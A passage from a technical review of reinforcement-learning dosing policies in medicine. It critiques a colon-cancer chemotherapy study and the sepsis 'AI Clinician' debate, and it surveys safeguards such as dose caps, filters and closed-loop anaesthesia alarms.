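Oncologists start from standard doses established in trials and scale them to the patient's body. The standard dose of irinotecan, for example, is 180 mg per square metre of body surface, or 306 mg for someone with 1.7 m². They describe departures from the standard by the *relative dose intensity*:

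$$\text{RDI} = \frac{\text{dose delivered per day of treatment}}{\text{standard dose per day of treatment}} \times 100\%$$

A patient who receives 80% of the standard dose every 16 days instead of every 14 has an RDI of 70%. Protocols also fix the length of treatment. According to StatPearls' *Medical Oncology*, the standard course after surgery for colon cancer is six months, and researchers set up an international trial to test whether three months might be enough for low-risk patients.

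In *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, Shiranthika (2021) learned a policy from hospital records in Taiwan. Such records may contain little variation in dose. Patient 37, for example, received 800 mg of cetuximab, 270 mg of irinotecan and 640 mg of 5-fluorouracil (5-FU) in the first cycle. The oncologist cut irinotecan to 216 mg and 5-FU to 480 mg in the second cycle, then kept all three doses the same through the sixth. If the oncologist made this one change because of side effects, the data are also confounded by indication, because patients who tolerate treatment badly get lower doses.

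### What simulated tumours leave out

Most researchers have avoided these problems by simulating the patient. In 2009 Yufan Zhao, Michael Kosorok and Donglin Zeng published an influential early example, in which a program chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1 each month. Two equations give the monthly changes in toxicity $W$ and tumour size $M$:

$$\Delta W = 0.1\,\max(M, M_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

$$\Delta M = 0.15\,\max(W, W_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

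Here $M_0$ and $W_0$ are the starting values, and the second equation applies only while there is a tumour. If a patient starts with toxicity and tumour size both at 1, a month at full dose raises toxicity by 0.7 and shrinks the tumour by 0.45. A month without the drug lowers toxicity by 0.5 but lets the tumour grow by 0.75, so the program has to balance toxicity against tumour size.

The equations capture the basic dilemma of chemotherapy, but in them the drug works equally well in every patient and every month, so the tumour never becomes resistant. Toxicity is a single number that drops as soon as treatment pauses, whereas in real patients damaged nerves may recover slowly or never. The same number also covers both hair loss and dangerous infections.

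Gregory Yauney and Pratik Shah simulated treatment for brain tumours in 2018. Their policy chose doses of temozolomide or of a three-drug combination, and *Artificial intelligence for precision oncology* reports that it learned to use lower doses and fewer cycles. They rewarded the policy for reducing tumour diameter but subtracted points for the drug given, so the reward itself encouraged using less drug, as it may have for propofol. Dose is also a poor measure of toxicity, because the same dose can be harmless to one patient and put another in hospital.

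Shiranthika also started with a simulation of normal cells, tumour cells, immune cells and the drug. She let the policy choose doses of 0.7 to 1 for young patients and 0.5 to 0.75 for elderly patients with other illnesses, so the finding that young patients should receive more was largely an assumption. To test robustness, she lowered all the model's parameters by 12% or raised them by 18%, which mostly slows down or speeds up the whole disease. Real patients could differ in only some parameters, which this test doesn't cover.

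Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, point out that it is often prohibitively difficult to confirm that a model's parameters fit a particular patient. They trained a policy on average parameters but gave it regular readings of bone marrow density so that it could respond to toxicity. When the parameters changed, its schedules held up better than schedules from classical control methods. Feedback also helped the propofol controller of Moore and colleagues in this way, but an oncologist gets far fewer chances to correct a dose than an anaesthetist.

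Shiranthika came to think her simulation was inadequate for people. She notes that the equations in this literature come from experiments on mice and cells, and that they leave out much of what oncologists consider, such as age, other illnesses and general fitness, so she turned to hospital records.

### Forty patients with colon cancer

Shiranthika's dataset covers 40 patients with stage IV colon cancer (cancer that has spread to other organs). The 23 women and 17 men, aged 39 to 84, received their first line of chemotherapy between 2017 and 2020. The records contain 575 rows, roughly one per treatment cycle. She excluded patients with fewer than six or more than 15 cycles, which left 34, then trained the policy on 27 of them and tested it on the other seven. The 27 patients in some of her table titles are the training set only.

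The exclusion may have removed some of the most useful records for studying safety. Chemotherapy usually continues until it proves futile or the side effects become intolerable, as *Reinforcement learning strategies in cancer chemotherapy treatments* describes, so patients who stopped after three or four cycles are more likely to have died, deteriorated or reacted badly.

The policy sets doses for six drugs: irinotecan, oxaliplatin, 5-FU, Xeloda (a tablet that the body converts to 5-FU), and the antibodies cetuximab and bevacizumab. Following Taiwan's insurance rules, Shiranthika treats three pairs of drugs as substitutes: cetuximab and bevacizumab, 5-FU and Xeloda, and irinotecan and oxaliplatin. But cetuximab doesn't help patients whose tumours carry certain mutations in the RAS genes. Oncologists test for these mutations before prescribing it, whereas the policy's inputs include no genetic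 tests.

They do include tumour size, weight, side effects, other illnesses and a standard score of physical fitness. For each cycle, an oncologist summarised these in a rating from 0 to 10, which serves as the patient's state. Shiranthika then trained a classifier to predict the rating for new patients, and its accuracy was about 89%.

That figure is probably too high. For at least one of the two classifiers she compared, she copied cases with rarer ratings until every rating was equally common. The test cases for both classifiers are spread almost evenly over the ratings, which suggests that they include copies, and the training data may have contained copies of the same cases. The classifier identified every test case with a rating of 3 or 4. For a rating of 8, the most common rating and the only one that needed no copies, it was right 52% of the time.

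### A reward that barely counts side effects

The reward for each cycle is the sum of several parts:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tumour grew / shrank / disappeared | −6 / +2 / +6 |
| Weight rose / fell | +1 / −1 |
| Side effects became worse / better | −2 / +2 |
| Complete response / partial response | +120 / +60 |
| Stable disease / disease progression | +30 / −60 |
| Death | −200 |

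In the reward, response to treatment outweighs everything except death. Shiranthika calculates side effects from a hospital index in which mild hair loss adds 1 point and the most severe febrile neutropenia, a fever with very few white blood cells that can be fatal, adds 24. But the reward uses only the direction of change in the index, so it subtracts 2 points for either one. If the severe condition persists into the next cycle, the reward subtracts nothing more. A policy that moved a patient from stable disease to a partial response would gain 30 points, enough to offset the penalty for worse side effects in 15 cycles.

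Seven cycles of stable disease earn 210 points before discounting, so a patient who then dies still finishes with a positive total despite the penalty for death.

Tumour size has a different problem, because the hospital scanned patients only every three or four months, or about every six cycles, and Shiranthika interpolated the sizes between scans. Suppose a tumour shrinks after the first two doses and then starts to grow back, but is still smaller at the next scan than at the previous one. A straight line between the scans shows steady shrinkage, so even the doses that had stopped working earn the +2. The interpolated size at the third cycle also depends on the next scan, so it contains information from the future, as the propofol policy's target pressure did.

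### Learning from invented patients

Because there were so few cycles to learn from, Shiranthika combined CQL with *model-based offline policy optimisation* (MOPO). MOPO trains a group of neural networks on the records to predict a patient's next state and reward. It then starts from a recorded state, uses the policy to choose a dose, picks one of the networks at random to predict the result, and repeats this from the predicted state. It adds these simulated cycles to the real ones in the dataset.

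To discourage doses that look good only because the networks are wrong about them, MOPO lowers the predicted reward $\hat r$ according to the networks' uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks gives for its prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty lowers the reward. Suppose the usual dose has a predicted reward of 30 with an uncertainty of 2, and an unfamiliar dose has a predicted reward of 60 with an uncertainty of 20. With $\lambda = 1$ the adjusted rewards are 28 and 40, so the unfamiliar dose still scores higher. The usual dose scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.67. Shiranthika compared 34,992 combinations of settings but did not vary $\lambda$.

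The penalty also relies on the networks' uncertainty being high when their predictions are wrong. All of them learn from the same 27 patients, so they could agree closely and still be badly wrong. If fitter patients received higher doses and also did better, every network may predict better outcomes from higher doses, including doses nobody received. The largest recorded dose of 5-FU was about 109% of the standard, so the records cannot show how toxic 150% would be.

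Small errors also accumulate from cycle to cycle. If a network underestimates tumour size by 5% at every cycle, a tumour that hasn't changed will appear to have shrunk to 70% of its size after seven cycles. That is about the threshold at which Shiranthika reclassifies stable disease as a partial response and doubles the reward from 30 to 60.

Combining the two methods may also weaken CQL. MOPO adds simulated cycles in which the policy chose the dose. If CQL treats these as ordinary records, an unusual dose that the policy often chose will look common, and CQL will penalise it less.

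Shiranthika's measurements give little reason to trust the networks. On test data, the networks' uncertainty rose as training went on, and the error in their predicted rewards showed no clear trend. She also writes that MOPO should in theory only improve on the recorded treatment, but in practice often fails to match expert performance even when it learns from expert data.

Oxaliplatin is the clearest case of a recommendation without evidence. Only one of the 40 patients had received it, and Shiranthika excluded that patient before training, so the training data gave no basis for judging whether a dose was reasonable. The policy nevertheless recommends a combination with 65 mg of oxaliplatin for patient 37 in the first cycle and one with 84 mg in the fourth.

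### Comparing the policy with the oncologist

The main test compared the policy's doses with those the oncologist gave the seven test patients. The average difference was 190 mg with five patients in the training set, and it fell steadily as the set grew, to 130 mg with 20 patients and 94 mg with 27. (Shiranthika gives 87 mg for 27 patients, but that average leaves out Xeloda, which the other averages include.) More data helped the policy imitate the oncologist, but as with propofol, matching the clinician's doses more closely is not evidence that patients would benefit.

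Some recommendations also differed from the oncologist's doses by much more than the average suggests. In the third cycle, the policy recommended 145 mg of irinotecan for patient 37, a third less than the oncologist gave. For patient 13, it recommended 320 mg, 48% more than the 216 mg given. Shiranthika presented patient 13 as a new patient, although the model had apparently learned from all 40. She describes both recommendations as clinically acceptable. But irinotecan can cause severe diarrhoea and low white cell counts, so many oncologists would want a good reason before increasing the dose by about half.

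A simple comparison would have put the results in perspective. For patient 37, repeating the previous cycle's dose would have matched the oncologist exactly in every cycle from the third to the sixth. From the second cycle onwards, this rule misses the oncologist's 5-FU dose by an average of 32 mg, and the policy misses it by 62 mg. The rule is closer for the other two drugs as well. (These figures use the doses that Shiranthika lists for each cycle. Her summary table gives a larger average 5-FU difference for this patient, 116 mg over all six cycles, where the listed doses give 58.)

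Shiranthika also reports that the policy's doses would have earned patient 37 a higher reward in every cycle than the oncologist's did. The policy's rewards are predictions from the learned model, while the oncologist's come from what happened to the patient. She did not check these predictions with importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation. She chose among the many settings by the size of the error in the Q-learning update, which measures whether the value estimates agree with each other, but estimates that agree can still be wrong about patients. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a 2025 study of offline learning, warns that policies are sensitive to such settings and often do well in development but fail in use.

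### What the supervising oncologist adds

The oncologist contributes to this policy in several ways. The rating of the patient's state can reflect things that the other inputs miss, such as how frail someone looks. In the tests, the oncologist's prescription also determined which drugs to compare, leaving the policy to set the amounts. Finally, Shiranthika mixes the policy's dose with past practice:

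$$\text{recommended dose} = 0.4 \times \text{oncologists' dose} + 0.6 \times \text{policy's dose}$$

Mixing the policy's dose with the oncologists' dose makes the recommendations less extreme, but it also affects the test. If the formula uses the dose that the test patient received, the recommendation must be closer to that dose than the policy's own choice is. In the second cycle, patient 37 received 480 mg of 5-FU and the recommendation was 596 mg, or 24% more. In that case, the policy's own dose would have been about 673 mg, or 40% more than the patient received. For irinotecan, the recommended dose was 145 mg and the policy's own dose would have been about 98 mg, less than half of what the oncologist gave.

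Averaging also gives little protection against gross errors. If the policy recommends three times the normal dose, the patient still gets 2.2 times the normal dose. An oncologist who reviewed the recommendation would probably reject it.

*Supervised Optimal Chemotherapy Regimen Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a journal paper from the same project, makes this supervision its main proposal. It again uses 40 patients with stage IV colon cancer, now divided into those treated with bevacizumab and those treated with cetuximab. It reports that including oncologists' earlier decisions stabilised the regimen and concludes that the system could support oncologists. But mixing any schedule with nearly constant doses makes it steadier, whether or not the schedule is good for the patient.

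### What 27 patients can support

Suppose oncologists give the full dose of a drug at 80% of cycles and a reduced dose at 20%, independently each time. Among 27 patients, the expected number who receive six full doses in a row is

$$27 \times 0.8^6 \approx 7$$

If a policy instead recommends a reduced dose in the second and fifth cycles and full doses in the other four, the expected number is

$$27 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.44$$

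More likely than not, no patient has had that sequence. If three drugs each followed this pattern independently, about one patient in 230,000 would have received the recommended sequence for all three. Oncologists often reduce several drugs together and then keep them reduced, so some sequences would be more common than this calculation suggests, while a policy that varies its doses from cycle to cycle would match even fewer patients.

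Data from 27 people provide little to generalise from, although a learned policy can draw on similar patients and doesn't need an exact match for every sequence. Even a trial of a single decision would need about 95 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the response rate from 40% to 60%. Shiranthika's policy has to learn how the doses of several drugs should change over at least six cycles.

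Rare harm is even harder to rule out. If none of 27 patients had a fatal reaction to a dose, the true risk could still be as high as 10.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. With seven test patients, it could be as high as 35%. A dataset of this size is far too small to show that a new dosing schedule is safe, but it is enough to try out software, describe how one hospital doses its patients and suggest ideas for a larger study.

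Pooling records from many hospitals would help, but if the hospitals all follow the same protocol, the larger dataset mostly repeats the same few schedules. Trials that assign patients to different doses would add the missing variation. Older records might too, though drugs and protocols have changed since.

### Cancer policies since 2025

More recent work has not filled the gap. *GenomicRL* (Beg, 2025) used genetic and clinical information to recommend treatment for cancer at the junction of the stomach and oesophagus. The baseline, a conventional prediction model, matched clinicians' decisions exactly in 64% of cases, or 70% after Beg added synthetic data to its training. Those figures again measure agreement with clinicians, whose choices could often be wrong, since only about a fifth of patients with this cancer survive for five years. *Predictive Modeling for Personalized Cancer Therapy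 Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to simulated tumours and aims to delay drug resistance by adjusting treatment as the tumour evolves.

A search of PubMed and the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no test on patients of a chemotherapy policy learned from records. The search used only one general query in each database, so it could have missed such a test. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, still lists chemotherapy scheduling among the potential uses of reinforcement learning and calls for prospective validation before any such system treats patients.

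## The case that records alone cannot justify use on patients

The claim that a policy would do better than clinicians is a causal one, because it means that the same patients would have had better outcomes with different treatment. Nobody observed those outcomes, so a retrospective score can only estimate them. Critics of record-based claims argue that the estimate rests on assumptions that the records can only partly confirm. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned by chance, so the groups are alike on average even in ways that nobody recorded, but records of ordinary care don't provide this protection.

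### What a retrospective score takes for granted

| The score is sound only if | What the records can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is adequate | How often clinicians gave the recommended treatments to similar patients | What happens under treatments nobody gave |
| No important cause of treatment is missing | Whether the hospital recorded a known cause | Whether clinicians acted on something nobody wrote down |
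| The state is a good enough summary of the patient | Whether a different summary changes the policy | Whether all the summaries tried leave out the same thing |
| The reward reflects what patients need | Whether a short-term measure goes with survival | Whether improving that measure improves survival |
| The time steps are short enough | How much changes within a step, if the original times survive | What happened between measurements |

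Coverage is the easiest of these to check, and Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining how the weights are spread over patients. It is hardest to check for missing causes. For example, an anaesthetist might see heavy bleeding and lower the propofol rate before the blood pressure falls. If the bleeding isn't in the data, the records show a lower dose followed by a worse outcome, and an algorithm may attribute the outcome to the dose. Gottesman and colleagues write that no statistical test can establish that the data include every such factor, so researchers have to ask clinicians what guides their decisions. Spear, Pope and Sebire, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, likewise treat retrospective evaluation as a causal problem with unverifiable assumptions, and conclude that the existing sepsis studies cannot be considered statistically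 robust.

Recording a factor isn't enough if the policy's state leaves it out, as the propofol policy's state left out earlier doses. The treatments a policy can choose from also matter. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than clinicians. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give. The overuse disappeared once the program could also give fluids and vasopressors.

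### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these conditions concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors to restore circulation but disagree about how much of each to use. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that current practice probably harms some patients. They presented a policy, the AI Clinician, that they said was reliably better on average.

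The researchers used 48 measurements from patients in MIMIC-III to define 750 patient states. Every four hours, the policy selected one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. To keep the policy near clinical practice, the researchers excluded any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times after a given treatment.

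The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 versions, each built from a different random selection of the data. Each version was scored by weighted importance sampling on patients left out of its training, and the one with the highest lower confidence limit was kept. Picking the best of 500 tends to favour a version that scored well by chance, so the chosen one was also tested on a second American database with 79,073 admissions. It scored 84.5 there, and the clinicians scored 56.9. It recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

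Converting the scores to mortality shows how large this claim is. The discount factor was 0.99, and stays in MIMIC-III averaged 14.4 steps, so survival is worth about 87 points at the start of an average stay. If stays in the second database were similar, the clinicians' score implies a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded, while the AI Clinician's score implies less than 2%. Better dosing of two kinds of treatment might save some patients with sepsis, but it is very unlikely to prevent nearly all the deaths.

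### How withholding treatment can score well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's chart, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues found the same with a form of weighted importance sampling in their own sepsis data. The only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those whom doctors left untreated, and these were mostly the least ill.

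Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records held almost no examples of these patients receiving minimal treatment, extrapolation error could make it look like the better choice.

This mistake can then improve a policy's estimated performance. Suppose 9,000 patients with moderate sepsis all receive a standard treatment, and 10% die. Another 1,000 are much sicker. Doctors treat all of them aggressively, and half die, so overall mortality is 14%. A new policy agrees with the doctors about the 9,000 but recommends minimal treatment for the 1,000. None of the sickest patients received the treatment it recommends, so weighted importance sampling averages over only the other 9,000 and estimates the policy's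 mortality at 10%. If minimal treatment would kill every one of the sickest patients, the policy's true mortality is 19%.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep every patient in the calculation by "softening" the policy for the evaluation. They gave its recommended treatment a probability of 99% and divided the remaining 1% equally among the other 24. But a patient who received one of those 24 then counts about 1/2,400 as much as one who received the recommended treatment, other things being equal. In the example, the 1,000 sickest patients would together count less than half as much as one ordinary patient.

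The AI Clinician's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy and got the expected U-shape, with mortality rising as the difference grew. They then made the same plot for a policy that chose at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced a similar U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

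This happens because sicker patients get higher doses, and when the recommended dose is zero, the gap between the given and recommended doses equals the given dose. The other curves look similar because a few patients receive very large doses, and most recommended doses are close to zero on a scale that includes those. Despite this warning, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again reports that mortality was mostly lower when clinicians' doses were close to the model's.

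### The reply

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a program trained on it could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. They thought a reward based only on survival made this worse, because it gave no credit for keeping blood pressure at a safe level during treatment.

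They built their own version of the AI Clinician. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the usual target. This is a weak test of the original AI Clinician because they used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and 40% of whom died.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) made this point in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and added that one patient's chart proves nothing about a policy. They accepted that four-hour intervals are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data. They defended the survival reward more firmly, since treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can still reduce long-term survival. This is a good reason to distrust short-term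 rewards, but it doesn't solve the problem that blood pressure can collapse between two averages.

They agreed that the method keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates the no-treatment policy. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But the evaluation can exclude the sickest patients whether a policy recommends more treatment than their doctors gave or less. It would have been more convincing to show how ill the most heavily weighted patients were.

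They also offered two checks of the model. The first found that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This is somewhat reassuring about coverage, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended a treatment that at most 5% of patients had received. The second check was a simulation, which predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the clinicians' treatment, so the match is little evidence of what would happen under the AI Clinician's.

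Komorowski and colleagues called the policy a proof of concept, said it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly, and wrote that prospective testing must come first. Three of them, including Komorowski, had also co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues. By 2019 the two sides agreed that the AI Clinician shouldn't yet treat anyone, but they still disagreed about how much its score meant. Such scores remain in use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of physicians who receive AI advice, reports an estimated difference in value between the recommended treatments and the original clinicians' policy.

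### When random treatment wins

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much such scores depend on researchers' choices. They compared ten policies on the MIMIC-III sepsis data, using nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random starts, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the measures were retrospective scores, and four measured how closely a policy followed clinicians. Four policies came from offline reinforcement learning, one came from supervised learning (a network trained to predict the clinicians' choices), and five were naive rules that nobody would recommend.

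The scores below cover the whole test set and use a reward based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. Values closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' actual average return was −4.39. The middle column shows the results of repeating weighted importance sampling on random resamples of the patients.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, resampled | Doubly robust |
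|---|---|---|---|
| Naive "weight" rule | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Supervised learning | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

Under ordinary weighted importance sampling, random treatment scored higher than the clinicians, the supervised network and every learned policy except the deep Q-network. With resampling, random treatment no longer scored higher than the clinicians, and the "weight" rule fell from first place to below the supervised network. The doubly robust scores were even stranger, placing every policy far ahead of the clinicians, including the one that gave no drugs, and ranking maximum doses for everyone second.

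Some of these differences are noise. CQL's weighted importance sampling score had a standard deviation of 1.43 across the random starts, more than twice the gap between the clinicians and the top policy. But this noise is also a reason not to rely on a single score from a single run.

The ranking also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network won most often with the NEWS2 reward, while CQL won most often with a reward for survival alone. When the reward used an organ failure score, supervised learning won more often than any reinforcement learning method. The deep Q-network scored highly even though its agreement with clinicians was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the supervised network.

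Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model that estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. The model was often least accurate for small probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Recalibrating it, a standard remedy, made the largest weights even larger, and some naive rules still scored higher than the clinicians under each of the three rewards.

These results come from one dataset and don't show that learned policies are bad. With the survival reward, the learned policies generally beat the naive rules. In patients whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, CQL scored −1.90, against −3.01 for supervised learning and −3.41 for the clinicians, and its choices also matched the clinicians' slightly better. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular patients. But in the same group, giving everyone the maximum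 dose ranked first on the doubly robust score, so a favourable result there needs to be confirmed another way.

### A filter before a trial

Defenders of retrospective evaluation can answer that they never meant it to replace a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and they expose patients to risk, so researchers need a way to choose which policies to test. They can at least use records to rule out the worst candidates without harming anybody.

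They can also point out that many of the doses doctors choose unaided are unproven. Komorowski and colleagues note that, after decades of research, nobody knows how much fluid an individual patient with sepsis needs, when to start vasopressors, or what blood pressure to aim for. Trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, describes the effect of treatment on an individual patient's outcome as largely unknowable. Requiring proof only for the computer's recommendations would protect doctors' existing habits, including harmful ones.

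The critics accept much of this. Jeter and colleagues consider reinforcement learning generally appropriate for building systems that advise clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues compare ignoring the records to telling doctors to learn only from their own patients, and think it unethical to leave useful data unused. Under their recommendations, researchers could use records to choose among treatments that clinicians already give often, and to propose small changes to practice worth exploring further. They also ask researchers to report how many patients an estimate actually depends on, and to have clinicians examine the state, the reward and the cases where the policy departs from practice.

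They don't accept that uncertainty about usual care counts in favour of the alternative. Hospitals know roughly how many patients die under present treatment, flawed as it may be, but have only an estimate for a new policy. If doctors don't know which of two doses is better, it is ethical to compare them in a trial, but that uncertainty gives no reason to adopt either one.

An evaluation is also useful for screening policies only if it rejects bad ones. Suppose five of every 100 candidate policies would help patients, and the evaluation passes 80% of those but also half of the rest. About 52 policies pass, of which only four would help patients. If it passed just 5% of the bad policies, nearly half of those that passed would help. Luo and colleagues therefore want researchers to include random, no-drug and maximum-dose policies in every comparison. If one of these scores higher than the clinicians,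 the evaluation has failed a basic test, and a learned policy's high score on it is poor grounds even for a trial.

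## The case for limits, monitors and refusal around the policy

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants assume that every part will eventually fail, so they add safeguards to limit the damage. Supporters of the third position want hospitals to treat a learned policy the same way. They expect a policy to make some mistakes even if it was trained conservatively and scored well in retrospective evaluation, so they think safety has to come from a surrounding system that limits the policy's recommendations, checks them against the patient's condition and can refuse them.

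This position is attractive because doctors can often agree that a dose is dangerous even when they disagree about which dose is best. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), whose group includes some of the AI Clinician's creators, make this argument about sepsis in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They say that designers should build safety into such a system from the start instead of adding it at the end.

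### Limits on doses and combinations

The simplest safeguard is a maximum dose. It protects against gross errors whatever their cause, whether a wrong value estimate, a mistyped body weight or a software fault. But a single maximum has to suit every patient, so it is usually loose. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, capped the estimated concentration of propofol in the brain at 15 µg/ml. Their patients needed a median of between 1.8 and 2.6 µg/ml, depending on the method of control. The equation they used for an average patient is

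$$\text{BIS} = 100 - 100\,\frac{C^{3.01}}{C^{3.01} + 2.5^{3.01}}$$

where $C$ is that concentration. At 15 µg/ml it gives a BIS of about 0.5, which means almost no detectable brain activity. The cap would eventually stop a runaway pump, but it would allow a serious overdose first.

A limit on the pump's rate doesn't directly limit how much drug accumulates in the body. Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicit Reference Governor Scheme for Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, therefore propose an add-on unit that enforces limits on both the infusion rate and the blood concentration. Such a unit has to predict concentrations, because nobody can remove propofol from the patient once it has been infused. Suppose the brain concentration is 4.8 µg/ml, its limit is 5, and the blood concentration is 8. If the drug passes from blood to brain with a rate constant of 0.15 per minute, the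 brain concentration is rising by $0.15 \times (8 - 4.8) = 0.48$ µg/ml per minute. It will pass the limit in about half a minute even if the pump stops now.

In control engineering, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some action can still keep the patient within the limits. A device that allows only doses that leave the patient inside this set will never bring the patient to a state where breaching a limit is unavoidable. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, note that the method needs an accurate model of the patient. If patients vary a lot and the device must be safe for all of them, the set may shrink until the device can do very little. It may even become empty, in which case no dose satisfies the guarantee.

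Limits on single settings also allow dangerous combinations, such as low PEEP with high oxygen in severe ARDS. A *mask* removes forbidden combinations from the list of options before the policy chooses. A *filter*, like the one on the diabetes policy, replaces any choice that breaks a rule.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a sepsis benchmark derived from MIMIC-III to compare training a policy to follow safety rules with filtering its decisions during use. They trained the policy with penalties for breaking four rules from the 2021 international sepsis guidelines. It still broke them 22.88% of the time, the lowest rate of any method they compared. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.41%, a cut of 98.2% (the abstract gives 97.2%). These results support the third position, since even a policy trained to obey the rules needed an external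 filter to enforce them. However, the filter had to change about 21% of the policy's decisions, and the 78.4% survival rate in the abstract is for the policy without the filter.

### What closed-loop anaesthesia devices already do

Researchers have used several layers of protection in devices that adjust propofol automatically, though most of these devices use conventional controllers instead of learned policies. Neckebroek and colleagues tested two such controllers and a manual method in 36 patients sedated after heart surgery. When brain signal quality fell below 50%, the system stopped adjusting the dose, held the last target concentration and alerted the nurse. It resumed control when the signal recovered. If the control began to oscillate, another alarm sounded and the nurse could take over.

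One controller was active for an average of 93% of the session and the other for 99%. Sessions with the first averaged 339 minutes, so those patients spent about 24 minutes on average without automatic adjustment. Holding the dose for a few minutes is usually reasonable, but less safe if the controller has just raised the dose in response to a bad reading.

As another safeguard, the researchers excluded people over 75 and those with chronic lung disease, severe kidney or liver failure, a previous stroke or a weak heart. The results therefore provide little evidence about the patients for whom a wrong dose would be most dangerous.

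Other devices are designed to avoid reacting to noise. The system in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* reads BIS every five seconds but adjusts the dose according to the average over three minutes. This prevents a brief disturbance from changing the infusion, but it delays the response to a real change. If BIS is 50 for two minutes, then jumps to 80 for one minute because the patient is waking, the average is only 60, still within the normal range. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* describes a controller that uses fuzzy logic, which blends rules gradually, partly to avoid abrupt changes in dose.

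Regulators also expect devices of this kind to cope with faults. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers automatic anaesthesia machines and ventilators. It warns of flawed algorithms, systems whose workings are unclear to users, and *automation bias*, the tendency to believe a machine without checking. According to RegDesk, a consultancy, the guidance defines a *fallback mode* as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. But the guidance makes no specific recommendations about machine learning and tells manufacturers to discuss designs that use it with the agency.

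That gap matters because the existing layers mostly detect bad signals and unstable control. A learned policy can recommend the wrong dose from accurate readings, and if that dose is steady and below the maximum, none of these alarms will sound.

### Conformal prediction and its use in ventilation

Conformal prediction can check the recommendation itself. It uses held-out cases to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate on similar cases. For ventilation, developers first train a network to predict how likely clinicians are to choose each setting. Each held-out case then gets a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the clinician's actual choice, so unexpected choices score high.

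With $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

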